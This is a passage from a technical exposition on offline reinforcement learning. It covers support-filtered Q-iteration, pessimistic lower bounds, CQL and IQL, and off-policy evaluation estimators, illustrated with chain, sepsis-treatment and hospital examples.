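If missing support causes the failure, an algorithm that ignores unsupported choices should avoid it. BCQL is only a partial test of this idea, because it checks how common an action is in a given state but not how common the state is. Liu and colleagues check both by filtering on $\mu(s,a)$, the joint probability of the state and action.

### The MBS algorithms

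They call their methods Marginalized Behavior Supported (MBS) algorithms. MBS-QI is fitted Q iteration with a filter:

1. Estimate the joint probability $\hat\mu(s,a)$ from the data. In a table, this is the share of records with that pair.
2. Choose a threshold $b$. Set $\zeta(s,a) = 1$ if $\hat\mu(s,a) \ge b$, and $\zeta(s,a) = 0$ otherwise.
3. Compute the targets $y_i = r_i + \gamma\max_{a'}\zeta(s'_i,a')\,f_t(s'_i,a')$.
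4. Regress the targets on the recorded pairs to get $f_{t+1}$, then repeat steps 3 and 4.
5. Return the policy $\hat\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \zeta(s,a)\,f_T(s,a)$.

MBS-PI adds the same filter to fitted policy iteration. Its evaluation targets replace the maximum with $\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,\zeta(s',a')\,f(s',a')$, and its improvement step picks the policy from a class $\Pi$ that maximises the average of $\zeta f$ over the recorded states. Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues call the zeros "pessimistic value estimates" in the published version of the same paper, *Provably Good Batch Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020).

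In the ten-state chain with one lucky completion, regression still gives the final step a value of 1. With a threshold of ten records ($b = 10/n$), however, the filter replaces that value with 0 in the target for state 9, so the lucky reward goes no further. Leaving at the start keeps its value of 0.5, and the algorithm leaves. The filter has no effect on the final step once it has ten records:

| Episodes in the dataset | Chance of wrongly advancing, no filter | With a ten-record threshold |
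|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | almost 0 |
| 2,000 | 16% | almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 3% |
| 14,000 | 5% | 4% |
| 100,000 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The risk still rises and then falls as the dataset grows, but it now peaks at about 4% instead of 16%. Ten records are enough to remove most lucky averages, but not all.

Liu and colleagues prove that the filtered values are the correct values for a modified process in which choosing a filtered pair ends the episode with no further reward. If true returns are never negative, a policy's value in the modified process can't exceed its value in the real one. The filter therefore understates the value of any policy that uses filtered pairs, and sampling error can cause an overestimate only through pairs with enough records.

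### The guarantees for MBS-PI and MBS-QI

The classical bounds assume a small concentrability coefficient. Liu and colleagues assume instead that no policy, at any time step, visits a pair with a probability (or density) above some $U$. In a discrete problem $U$ is at most 1. Wherever the filter lets a pair through, $\hat\mu(s,a)$ is at least $b$, so for any distribution $\nu$ that a policy can produce,

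$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\hat\mu(s,a)} \le \frac{U}{b} = C$$

Errors at the other pairs don't matter, because the algorithm replaces their values with 0. The coefficient $C$ therefore follows from the choice of threshold and no longer requires an assumption about all policies.

Theorem 1 compares the policy from MBS-PI with any policy $\tilde\pi$ that rarely uses filtered pairs, meaning that they make up at most a share $\epsilon_\zeta$ of its occupancy. Write $L$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, after at least $K$ improvement steps, with $K$ evaluation rounds in each,

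$$\begin{aligned}J(\tilde\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le{}& L^3C\,\big(e_n + 6V_{\max}\,\epsilon_\mu + 8\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathcal{F}}}\big)\\ &+ L^2\big(3V_{\max}\,\gamma^{K-1} + 2C\,\epsilon_\Pi\big) + L\,\epsilon_\zeta V_{\max}\end{aligned}$$

In words, the learned policy is nearly as good as the best well-supported policy, apart from these errors:

- $e_n$ is the sampling error, which is of the order of $V_{\max}\sqrt{\ln(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)/n}$.
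- $\epsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ measures how far the function class is from being complete for the filtered update.
- $\epsilon_\mu$ is the error in the estimated distribution.
- $\epsilon_\Pi$ measures how far the policy class is from containing the filtered greedy policy.
- $\gamma^{K-1}$ comes from stopping after a finite number of rounds.
- $\epsilon_\zeta$ covers the reward that the comparison policy may collect after using a filtered pair.

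The last term can be large even for a well-supported policy. If filtered pairs make up 1% of the comparison policy's occupancy and $\gamma = 0.95$, the term is $0.2\,V_{\max}$.

The bound no longer requires the data to cover every policy. It holds relative to the optimal policy if that policy seldom visits state-action pairs whose probability under the data distribution is below $2b$. The factor of 2 allows for errors in $\hat\mu$. If the best policy that the data supports is poor, the theorem guarantees only performance close to that policy's.

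The guarantee is numerically weak. With $C = 100$, a logarithm of 10 and $\gamma = 0.95$, reducing the sampling term $L^3C\,e_n$ to $0.1\,V_{\max}$ would take about $6\times10^{14}$ transitions, leaving out the unspecified constant. The choice of threshold also matters. With a fixed count of $n_0$ records, $b = n_0/n$ and

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{U\sqrt{n}}{n_0}$$

which grows as the dataset does. For the bound to shrink, the required number of records has to grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$. In the chain, $U$ is 1 because a policy that always advances is certain to reach each state in turn, so the ten-record threshold works there without any help from the theorem.

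The bound for MBS-QI is similar, with $L^2$ in place of $L^3$, but it has an extra term:

$$2L^2C\,\big\lVert Q^{\tilde\pi} - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}Q^{\tilde\pi}\big\rVert_{2,\mu}$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}$ is the filtered optimality update, and the norm is a root mean square over the data. The update uses the value of the best supported action at the next step, whereas $Q^{\tilde\pi}$ uses the value of the action that $\tilde\pi$ takes. Suppose $\tilde\pi$ takes a supported action worth 8 in a state where another supported action is worth 10. For a pair that always leads to this state, the difference is $0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$. The term is zero if $\tilde\pi$ always takes the best supported action, and it can be positive if $\tilde\pi$ relies on a filtered one. More data doesn't reduce it. Liu and colleagues say it can often be negligible in practice, as in their small test problems.

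### Experiments on CartPole and Hopper

Liu and colleagues tested MBS-QI on CartPole, a simulated cart that moves left or right to balance a pole. They divided its continuous measurements into 10,000 states and collected 10,000 transitions from a nearly optimal policy that sometimes acted at random. They varied the share of random actions from 10% to 90% and averaged the results for each share over ten random seeds.

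Liu and colleagues report that MBS-QI performed well at every share of random actions in the data, with higher returns than both fitted Q iteration and behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. One reviewer of the paper disputed the comparison with cloning, pointing out that cloning seemed to do better when the data contained few random actions. MBS-QI tied with SPIBB for most thresholds and shares of random actions, and was ahead only at its best threshold.

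The filter excluded most of the 20,000 state-action pairs. The pairs' probabilities add up to 1, so at most $1/b$ pairs can pass a threshold of $b$. A threshold of 0.001 requires ten records of a pair and lets through at most 1,000 pairs, and a threshold of 0.005 lets through at most 200. Higher thresholds generally worked better when the data contained fewer random actions, because the records were then concentrated on fewer pairs.

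The researchers chose the best threshold for each method by running the learned policies, which isn't possible with hospital records. They also tried three thresholds for MBS-QI but only two for BCQL. Another reviewer argued that this difference might invalidate the comparison, since all the methods seemed sensitive to the threshold.

For Hopper, the one-legged robot, Liu and colleagues added a state filter to BCQ, the neural-network version of BCQL. BCQ chooses among actions from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate examples similar to its training data. The new method, MBS-QL, used a second autoencoder to score how typical each recorded state was, and set the value of a next state to nearly zero if its score was in the lowest 2%. The dataset had 100,000 transitions from a noisy, nearly optimal policy that took a completely random action 30% of the time.

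Over five seeds, BCQ at first improved on both DDPG and behaviour cloning, but then its performance collapsed, while MBS-QL kept its gains. MBS-QL could also adjust the generated actions by up to 0.1, whereas BCQ's limit was 0.05. In a further test with limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, MBS-QL did better than BCQ at each limit.

Reviewers raised two doubts about this result. One noticed that BCQ scored around 1,000, compared with about 2,500 for a similar dataset in its original paper. The reply was that BCQ's performance drops after 300,000 training steps, but the reviewer found this explanation insufficient. Another reviewer asked why a state filter should help, since Hopper is deterministic and, in data made up of whole trajectories, a next state should be about as common as the state before it.

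The chain partly resolves the second doubt, because it shows that small differences at each step can lead to very rare states. Each state is half as common as the one before, so the state nine steps along is 512 times rarer than the first. However, the chain's error came from a random reward. Hopper is deterministic, so one record would be enough for a table to store the exact outcome, and any harm from rare states there must come from the network's approximation.

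### What a successful filter proves

In the earlier one-state example of divergence, the filter keeps the missing action out of both the targets and the final choice, which prevents the failure. In the two-state example with equal data on both states, any threshold up to 0.5 lets both through, so the estimates still diverge.

A reviewer raised a related objection to the claim that failed concentrability probably causes divergence in practice. They argued that divergence could also come from uncontrolled extrapolation, or from poor optimisation of neural networks, with errors that compound over the rounds.

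A filter that sets some next-state values to zero may help because it weakens bootstrapping, rather than because it removes wrong values. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, zeroing the values of a random 2% of next states reduces the future part of the targets by 2% on average, much like lowering $\gamma$ to 0.97. That shortens the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, from 100 steps to about 34, so errors accumulate less. Comparing the state filter with a random filter that removes the same share of values would test this explanation. If only the filter for rare states prevented the collapse, the evidence that poor coverage caused it would be much stronger.

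### Lower bounds for a whole policy

A filter treats a pair as either reliable or worthless. Pessimism can instead use everything the data say about a policy and choose the one with the highest lower bound on its return. Jiang and Xie describe a method of this kind from Xie and co-authors (2021):

1. For each policy $\pi$, estimate the mean squared Bellman error of every function in $\mathcal{F}$ on the data.
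2. Keep the functions whose estimated error is at most $\varepsilon_0$, the amount that chance could explain. Call this set $\mathcal{F}_\pi$.
3. Find the lowest return that any of them predicts: $J^-(\pi) = \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\pi} J_f(\pi)$.
4. Return the policy with the highest $J^-(\pi)$.

If the class contains $Q^\pi$, that function has no Bellman error and very probably stays in the set. The lowest prediction then can't exceed the true return. For any comparison policy $\pi_{\text{cp}}$,

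$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) &\le J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J^-(\hat\pi)\\ &\le J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J^-(\pi_{\text{cp}})\\ &\le \frac{\sqrt{2\varepsilon_0\,C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}}}{1-\gamma}\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $J^-(\hat\pi)$ is a lower bound, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound. The third line applies Bellman error telescoping and the change of distribution to the comparison policy. The calculation does not depend on the learned policy's own coverage. If that coverage is poor, many functions fit the data, and their lowest predicted return for the policy is low. The policy is then chosen only if even that prediction is higher than the other policies' lower bounds.

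This also relaxes the conditions on the function class. The class has to be Bellman complete only for the comparison policy, so that the lower bound on that policy's return is close to its true return. For every other policy, the class only has to contain that policy's true value function.

The two-drug regression shows what such bounds look like. With $\sigma = 1$ and true weights of 0.5, keep all weights that fit the 1,000 records to within two standard deviations. When the fitted weights equal the true ones, the bounds are:

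| Policy | Estimated value | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doses always high | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Always the same mixed combination | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Each mixed combination half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both doses always doubled | 2 | 0.13 | 1.87 |

Among the recorded combinations, a mixed one had the highest estimate in 16% of datasets. A mixed combination would need an estimate of about 2.35 to have the highest lower bound, which happens in roughly 0.1% of datasets. But if doubled doses are available, they have the highest lower bound, so choosing pessimistically offers no protection when the linear model is wrong.

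A simpler form of pessimism subtracts a margin from the estimated value of every state-action pair in each round. Jiang and Xie describe PEVI, an algorithm by Jin and co-authors (2020) that does this for linear models with a margin proportional to the estimate's standard deviation. It needs only ordinary regression, but it can be too cautious. It would subtract 1.41 for each of the two mixed combinations under the policy that alternates between them, although the errors cancel.

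Both approaches are hard to use with neural networks. Finding the lowest prediction among all consistent functions requires minimising and maximising at the same time, which can be difficult to tune. A practical version of the whole-policy method uses ordinary bootstrapped updates instead, but Jiang and Xie note that this breaks the guarantee. For PEVI, researchers often compute margins from the network's last layer as though its features were fixed, which also has no guarantee.

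### Conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and one-step improvement

Practical algorithms change the training in simpler ways. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and co-authors introduced in 2020, keeps the usual target but adds a penalty to the regression. In its common form for a list of actions, the penalty on a recorded pair $(s,a)$ is

$$\alpha\Big[\ln\sum_{\tilde a} e^{Q(s,\tilde a)} - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

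It lowers high values in a state and raises the value of the recorded action. The next target then takes its maximum over the lowered values. With a separate table entry for each pair and a regression loss of half the squared error, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $y$ is the average target, $\hat\pi_b$ is the observed frequency of the action, and $p$ is proportional to $e^{Q}$. An action with $p = 0.5$ that doctors chose 1% of the time loses $49\alpha$. The number of visits to the state cancels out, so this version has the same weakness as BCQL when an action is common but its state is rare.

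The penalty's effect also depends on how the function class links the values of different actions. In the one-state example, the model always gives the missing action 1.2 times the value of the recorded one, so CQL can't lower one value without lowering the other. The penalty reduces $w$ by at most $0.2\alpha$ in each round, while the growth is proportional to $w$. With $\alpha = 5$ and $w$ starting at zero, the estimates still diverge.

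Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov and co-authors introduced in 2021, never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. Its target is $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V$ is a separate function fitted to the values of recorded actions. The fit minimises the average of

$$\lvert\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\rvert\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the highest recorded value. IQL then trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that have high values.

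One-step improvement, which Brandfonbrener and co-authors studied in 2021, evaluates the behaviour policy and improves on it only once. Its targets average over the behaviour policy's next actions, so they never depend on the actions of an improved policy. The improvement step still needs a restriction, because an unrestricted greedy step can choose an action missing from the data, as the first step of policy iteration did in the one-state example.

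The chain with one lucky completion makes it easy to compare these targets. Suppose the data contain both actions equally often in states 2 to 10. If one action is worth $x$ and the other 0, the IQL fit gives the state a value of $\tau x$. After nine states, advancing from the start is worth $\tau^9$. One-step improvement gives the same result as $\tau = 0.5$:

| Method | Estimated value of advancing from the start | Choice with the higher estimate |
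|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 1 | Advance |
| MBS-QI, ten-record threshold | 0 | Leave |
| One-step improvement | 0.002 | Leave |
| IQL, $\tau = 0.9$ | 0.39 | Leave |
| IQL, $\tau = 0.95$ | 0.63 | Advance |

IQL avoids evaluating unrecorded actions, but a high $\tau$ still lets a lucky recorded reward inflate the estimated value of the starting state. A low $\tau$ protects against this because the estimates are then based on future decisions that are only somewhat better than the recorded ones.

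If the final step always gave a reward of 1, a dataset with one completion would look the same, and so would every estimate in the table. But advancing would then be the right choice, worth 1 compared with 0.5 for leaving, and the cautious methods would not choose it. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases from this dataset alone, so choosing well depends on outside knowledge of how likely such a reward is.

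### Staying close to the behaviour policy

Another common method penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln\big(\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s)\big)$. Jiang and Xie give two reasons why this is weak protection. The penalty limits the difference in action probabilities at each step, but small differences can multiply over a long sequence. The logarithm also grows so slowly that a huge ratio adds only a modest penalty.

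A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model to produce responses that people prefer, often with a KL penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Suppose the earlier model gives a response a probability of $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, and the new model gives it 5% while scaling down all its other responses equally. The KL divergence is only about 0.8, but the density ratio for that response is about 24 million. If the preference data contain nothing like this response, its estimated reward is an extrapolation. Jiang and Xie cite work by Huang and co-authors (2024) and Ye and co-authors (2024) as showing that such penalties alone don't keep a language model within the range of its data.

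### The costs of caution

The MBS algorithms give poorly supported actions a value of zero, which is pessimistic only if returns can't be negative, as Liu and colleagues assume. The sepsis rewards that Gottesman and colleagues used, +100 for survival and −100 for death, break this assumption. Without discounting, a patient with a 70% risk of death under every recorded treatment has an expected return of −40. A treatment that doctors never tried would have a filtered value of 0 and look better than the recorded ones. The algorithm would then recommend untried treatments for the sickest patients, which the filter was supposed to prevent. Rewards of 100 for survival and 0 for death, as in the study by Sun and Tang, avoid this problem.

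Replacing zero with the lowest possible value also works, but a value that is too low penalises some treatments too heavily. The general formula $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ gives −2,000 for the sepsis rewards with $\gamma = 0.95$, although no patient can score below −100. If every action in some state failed the filter, a treatment with a 1% chance of leading there would lose 19 points, compared with about 1 point for a fill value of −100.

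The joint distribution is also hard to estimate. One reviewer doubted that a variational autoencoder could do this in large environments with datasets of a reasonable size. The theorem's bound is very sensitive to errors in the estimate. With $C = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the term for $\epsilon_\mu$ exceeds $V_{\max}$ unless the estimated distribution is accurate to about two parts in ten million. In practice the requirement is milder, because the filter only needs to put each state-action pair on the correct side of the threshold. If a pair has 100 times the required number of records, the filter still classifies it correctly when the estimate is wrong by a factor of two.

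The data don't determine a correct value for the threshold $b$. Liu and colleagues suggest using the largest one that still keeps a substantial part of the state-action space, or setting it from the number of records needed for a reliable estimate. After training, they check how often the learned policy's actions pass the filter in the recorded states. If few do, they lower $b$ and train again. This check can detect a filter that is too strict, but it doesn't test whether the estimated values of the actions that pass are accurate.

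Any filter strict enough to exclude lucky records also excludes some good choices. If the chain's final step always paid 1, ordinary value iteration would find the best policy in 62% of datasets with 1,000 episodes, but with a ten-record threshold it would almost never do so. With 10,000 episodes, ordinary value iteration would almost always find the best policy, and the filtered version would find it about half the time.

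Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, make this objection to methods that penalise all unfamiliar actions equally. Their algorithm, DOSER, tries to separate useful unfamiliar actions from harmful ones:

1. Train a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from examples, on the recorded actions in each state, and another on the recorded states.
2. Add noise to a proposed action and let the model reconstruct it. If the error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data, treat the action as unfamiliar.
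3. Predict the next state with a separate model trained on the recorded transitions.
4. If that state is unfamiliar, or has a lower value than the one predicted after the best familiar action, push the unfamiliar action's value down towards $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$.
5. Otherwise, push its value towards that of the best familiar action plus the difference between the two next-state values.

DOSER finds the best familiar action by sampling ten actions from the diffusion model and taking the one with the highest estimated value. Wang and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods on standard benchmarks, especially when the recorded behaviour was poor. They also prove that the update converges to bounded values and give a performance guarantee that depends on the errors of the transition model and the detector.

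DOSER's weak point is its transition model, which has to predict the results of actions that the data hardly contain. If doctors never left the sickest patients untreated, a model trained on their records might predict that a very sick patient would remain stable without treatment. That predicted state would resemble states in the data and have a high value, so DOSER would reward withholding treatment instead of penalising it. The bonus also ignores differences in immediate reward, because it compares only the values of the next states.

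Selective penalties can let a policy choose good actions that are rare in the data when transitions are easy to predict, as they may be for a simulated robot with smooth, deterministic movement. In medicine, predicting transitions requires the same evidence that is missing for the value estimate. A researcher could test the transition model by withholding all records of one treatment and predicting their outcomes, but success wouldn't guarantee accuracy for a treatment that doctors always avoided.

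## Checking a learned policy before it is used

Researchers with a simulator can run a learned policy and measure its return. A hospital can't do this safely, so it has to estimate the return from records of doctors' past decisions, a task known as off-policy evaluation. Reusing the training data makes this estimate unreliable, because records that inflated an action's value by chance during training inflate it again. Holding back part of the data for evaluation removes this selection bias, but the held-back records come from the same doctors and contain no examples of treatments those doctors never used.

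Suppose a researcher has 1,000 episodes from the ten-state chain, trains on half of them and evaluates on the other half. There is a 61% chance that the evaluation half contains no completed episode. In that case, the researcher can see that no episode finished, but can't tell a chain that gives a reward of 0.3 on average from one that always gives 1. Off-policy evaluation can't supply the missing outcomes, but it can measure how many recorded outcomes are relevant to the policy's choices.

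### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reweights recorded episodes to match the frequencies that the new policy $\pi$ would produce. An episode of $H$ steps gets the weight

$$\rho = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the estimate is the average of $\rho G$ over $n$ episodes, where $G$ is an episode's return. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so $\rho$ is the ratio of the episode's probabilities under $\pi$ and $\pi_b$. Multiplying by it therefore gives the right average:

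$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\rho G] = J(\pi)$$

This holds if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action that $\pi$ might take. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\rho^2G^2] - J(\pi)^2\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\rho\,G^2] - J(\pi)^2\Big)$$

because one factor of $\rho$ converts the average under $\pi_b$ into an average under $\pi$. The variance is large when the episodes that $\pi$ would produce have large weights, which means that they are rare in the data.

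Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two equally likely actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy follows one fixed sequence that always earns a total of 1. An episode matches the sequence with probability $2^{-20}$ and then has a weight of $2^{20}$, or about a million. All other episodes have a weight of 0. A dataset of 10,000 episodes contains 0.0095 matches on average, so the importance-sampling estimate of the new policy's return is 0 in 99% of datasets and about 105 or more in the rest. Its average over datasets is exactly 1, but its standard deviation is about 10.

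Policies closer to the behaviour policy are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy takes the planned action with probability $q$ at each step, the average squared weight is $[2q^2 + 2(1-q)^2]^{20}$. Dividing $n$ by this number gives a rough equivalent number of episodes collected by the new policy itself:

| Probability of the planned action | Average squared weight | Equivalent episodes out of 10,000 |
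|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 4,600 |
| 0.75 | 87 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 20,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

Jiang and Xie give a general error bound that contains the factor $\sqrt{(C_A)^H/n}$, where $C_A$ is the largest ratio of action probabilities at a single step. The factor stays moderate over a long horizon $H$ only if $C_A$ is very close to 1.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes a step-wise version that weights each reward only by the actions up to that point. A reward at step 3 of the example then has a weight of at most 8. This doesn't help when the outcome is survival, because the only reward comes at the end.

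### What states add

If the process in this example has only one state, all 200,000 transitions in the same 10,000 episodes start from that state, with about 100,000 for each action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward of each action has a standard error of at most 0.0016, so the estimated total for any sequence of 20 actions is accurate to about 0.03. There are exponentially many action sequences but, as Jiang and Xie point out, they all pass through the same state, so records from one sequence also help estimate the others.

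The gain depends on a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose the reward is 1 when an action differs from the previous one and 0 when it is the same. In the random data, each action then earns a reward about half the time. A researcher who assumes a single state would estimate 0.5 per step for every policy, with each average based on 100,000 samples, but a policy that always alternates earns 1 per step and one that always repeats the same action earns nothing. Adding the previous action to the state solves the problem and still leaves about 47,500 records for each combination of previous and current action. Importance sampling is correct on average without this change because it compares whole sequences.

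Nobody knows everything that a patient's state should contain. Gottesman and colleagues grouped sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. When they repeated the clustering from four other random starting points, the learned policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

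### Other estimators

Weighted importance sampling divides the sum of $\rho G$ by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, so the estimate always lies within the range of the recorded returns. The estimate is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the dataset grows, and the variance is usually much lower. In the 20-step example, the estimate is undefined if no episode matches, and if only one matches, it equals that episode's return.

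The doubly robust estimator starts from a value function $\hat Q$ and uses importance weights only to correct its errors. With $\hat V(s)$ for the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ under the new policy, and $\rho_{1:t}$ for the weight up to step $t$, Jiang and Li's recursive definition for one episode expands to

$$\hat V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_{1:t}\Big(r_t + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

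where $\hat V(s_{H+1}) = 0$. If the behaviour probabilities are known, and neither $\hat Q$ nor the policy depends on the evaluation episodes, the estimate is unbiased even when $\hat Q$ is wrong. If the probabilities have to be estimated too, the bias disappears in large samples as long as either they or $\hat Q$ come from a correct model. A good $\hat Q$ leaves only small errors for the weights to multiply.

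Missing episodes remain a problem for the doubly robust estimator. In the 20-step example, suppose $\hat Q$ predicts 0.9 at every step of a sequence whose true value is 1. Unless an episode matches the whole sequence, every correction is zero and the estimate is 0.9. If one does match, the estimate jumps to 11.4. In 99% of datasets, no episode matches and the estimator returns the value function's prediction, whether or not it is accurate.

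Fitted Q evaluation applies the evaluation step of fitted policy iteration to the finished policy. It combines parts of different episodes, but it can extrapolate to actions missing from the data or diverge, for the same reasons as the original training. If it uses the same function class as the learner, it may repeat the learner's errors.

Density-ratio methods weight transitions instead of episodes. From the definition of occupancy,

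$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,r\right]$$

In the one-state process the ratio never exceeds 2, but in larger problems it is unknown. These methods fit it by requiring the visits to each state to equal those arriving from the starting distribution and from earlier states.

| Estimator | What the data need to cover | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|
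| Importance sampling | Whole action sequences | Behaviour probabilities |
| Weighted importance sampling | Whole action sequences, in enough episodes to make the average weight stable | Behaviour probabilities |
| Doubly robust | Whole action sequences wherever the value function is wrong | Behaviour probabilities or the value function |
| Fitted Q evaluation | State-action pairs the policy visits, or the feature directions it uses | The state, and Bellman completeness for this policy |
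| Density ratio | State-action pairs the policy visits | The state, and a function class that contains the ratio |

Jiang and Li compared several of these estimators on Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Their data came from 5,000 episodes of random actions, and their target policies mixed a learned policy with the random one. With a suitable split of the data, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than both forms of importance sampling for every mixture. On a sailing problem, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimator in two of the four comparisons.

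### A lower bound on the variance

Better estimators can't remove all of this variance without further assumptions. Jiang and Li consider a process in which the state is the complete history, so no two histories ever meet, and the only reward comes at the end. They prove that any unbiased estimator based on $n$ episodes has a variance of at least

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\rho_{1:t-1}^2\operatorname{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

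where $\operatorname{Var}_t$ is the variance of the next state's value, given the history and the last action. The doubly robust estimator with a perfect value function reaches this bound exactly. The remaining variance comes from chance in the process itself, multiplied by the squared weights.

If the 20-step sequence leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, only the final term contributes to the bound. That term is $2^{20}\times 0.25/10{,}000$, or about 26, so the standard deviation is at least 5 for a quantity known to be between 0 and 1. The bound doesn't apply to biased estimators, such as one that always answers 0.5, which would be closer to the truth but would ignore the data. Jiang and Li also discuss an easier case where different histories can lead to the same state, as in the one-state process.

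### Checks on the evidence

A single decision is enough to show how evaluation checks can fail. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients:

| | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that doctors give no treatment | 50% | 0.01% |
| Survival with treatment | 95% | 50% |
| Survival without treatment | 95% | 10% |

The doctors' policy has a survival rate of 86%. Never treating anyone would reduce it to 78%. In 82% of datasets collected under the doctors' policy, every severely ill patient received treatment, so weighted importance sampling evaluates the never-treat policy using only mildly ill patients and estimates survival at 95%. In most of the other datasets, one untreated severely ill patient has a weight of 10,000, and the estimate is 98% if that patient survived and 42% if they died.

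The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted episodes would give similar precision. A common formula is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

The effective sample size falls towards 1 when a single episode dominates, but it doesn't account for patients with no counterpart in the data. In the 82% of datasets with no untreated severely ill patient, the 4,000 untreated patients all have a weight of 2, so the effective sample size is 4,000, which looks reassuring. The average weight is more informative here. It should be about 1, but it is 0.8 because a fifth of the patient population is missing from the estimate.

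Researchers can also count how many of the policy's choices pass a support filter. In this example, the choice fails for all severely ill patients, who make up 20% of the total. The result depends on whether researchers count patients or states, since a policy can pass in most states but fail in the important ones. A policy can also pass at every step and still be poorly supported overall, as in the ten-state chain. A badly defined state can hide the problem too. If the records didn't distinguish mild from severe illness, withholding treatment would look like a common choice for all patients.

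Bootstrapping repeatedly draws patients from the dataset with replacement, recalculates the estimate each time and measures how much the estimates vary. The resulting intervals reflect variation among the recorded patients, but resampling can't produce an untreated severely ill patient if the dataset has none. The 95% interval for the never-treat policy is about 94.3% to 95.7%, far above the true 78%.

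Agreement among estimators is weak evidence if they all rely on data with the same gap. A regression that ignores severity would predict 95% survival without treatment for everybody. The doubly robust estimator would have no error to correct among the untreated patients, so it would return 95% too. Disagreement is more useful. Ordinary importance sampling gives 76% here because it effectively counts the missing patients as deaths, and the difference from 95% should prompt a closer look.

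An unrecorded reason for treatment can make all of these checks misleading. If doctors chose whom to treat using signs of illness that the database doesn't capture, the untreated patients were healthier than they appear in their records. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test on the data can establish that every such factor was measured, so clinicians have to judge whether the list of recorded factors is plausibly complete.

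### The sepsis-treatment policy

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed from 17,083 intensive-care admissions and described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They grouped patient measurements into 750 states, used the same 25 dose combinations and four-hour steps as the earlier sepsis example, and excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used policy iteration to find the best policy in the estimated process, repeated this for 500 different clusterings, and kept the policy whose estimated value on held-back data had the highest 95% lower bound.

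The researchers then evaluated this policy on 79,073 admissions from a separate database, which reduces the selection bias from picking the best of 500. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, weighted importance sampling gave the policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Without discounting, 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, half the 16.4% recorded in that database. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of about 14 steps, 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of less than 2%. It would be extraordinary for changes in the doses of two drugs to reduce mortality this much, so the estimate needs checking.

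Their evaluation assumed that the policy follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and takes one of the other 24 actions otherwise. This gives every patient a non-zero weight. But if the 1% is spread evenly, the recommended action is about 2,400 times as likely as any other, so a patient whose doctor disagreed with the policy a few times has almost no influence on the estimate. Counting non-zero weights would greatly overstate the effective sample size for a policy softened this way.

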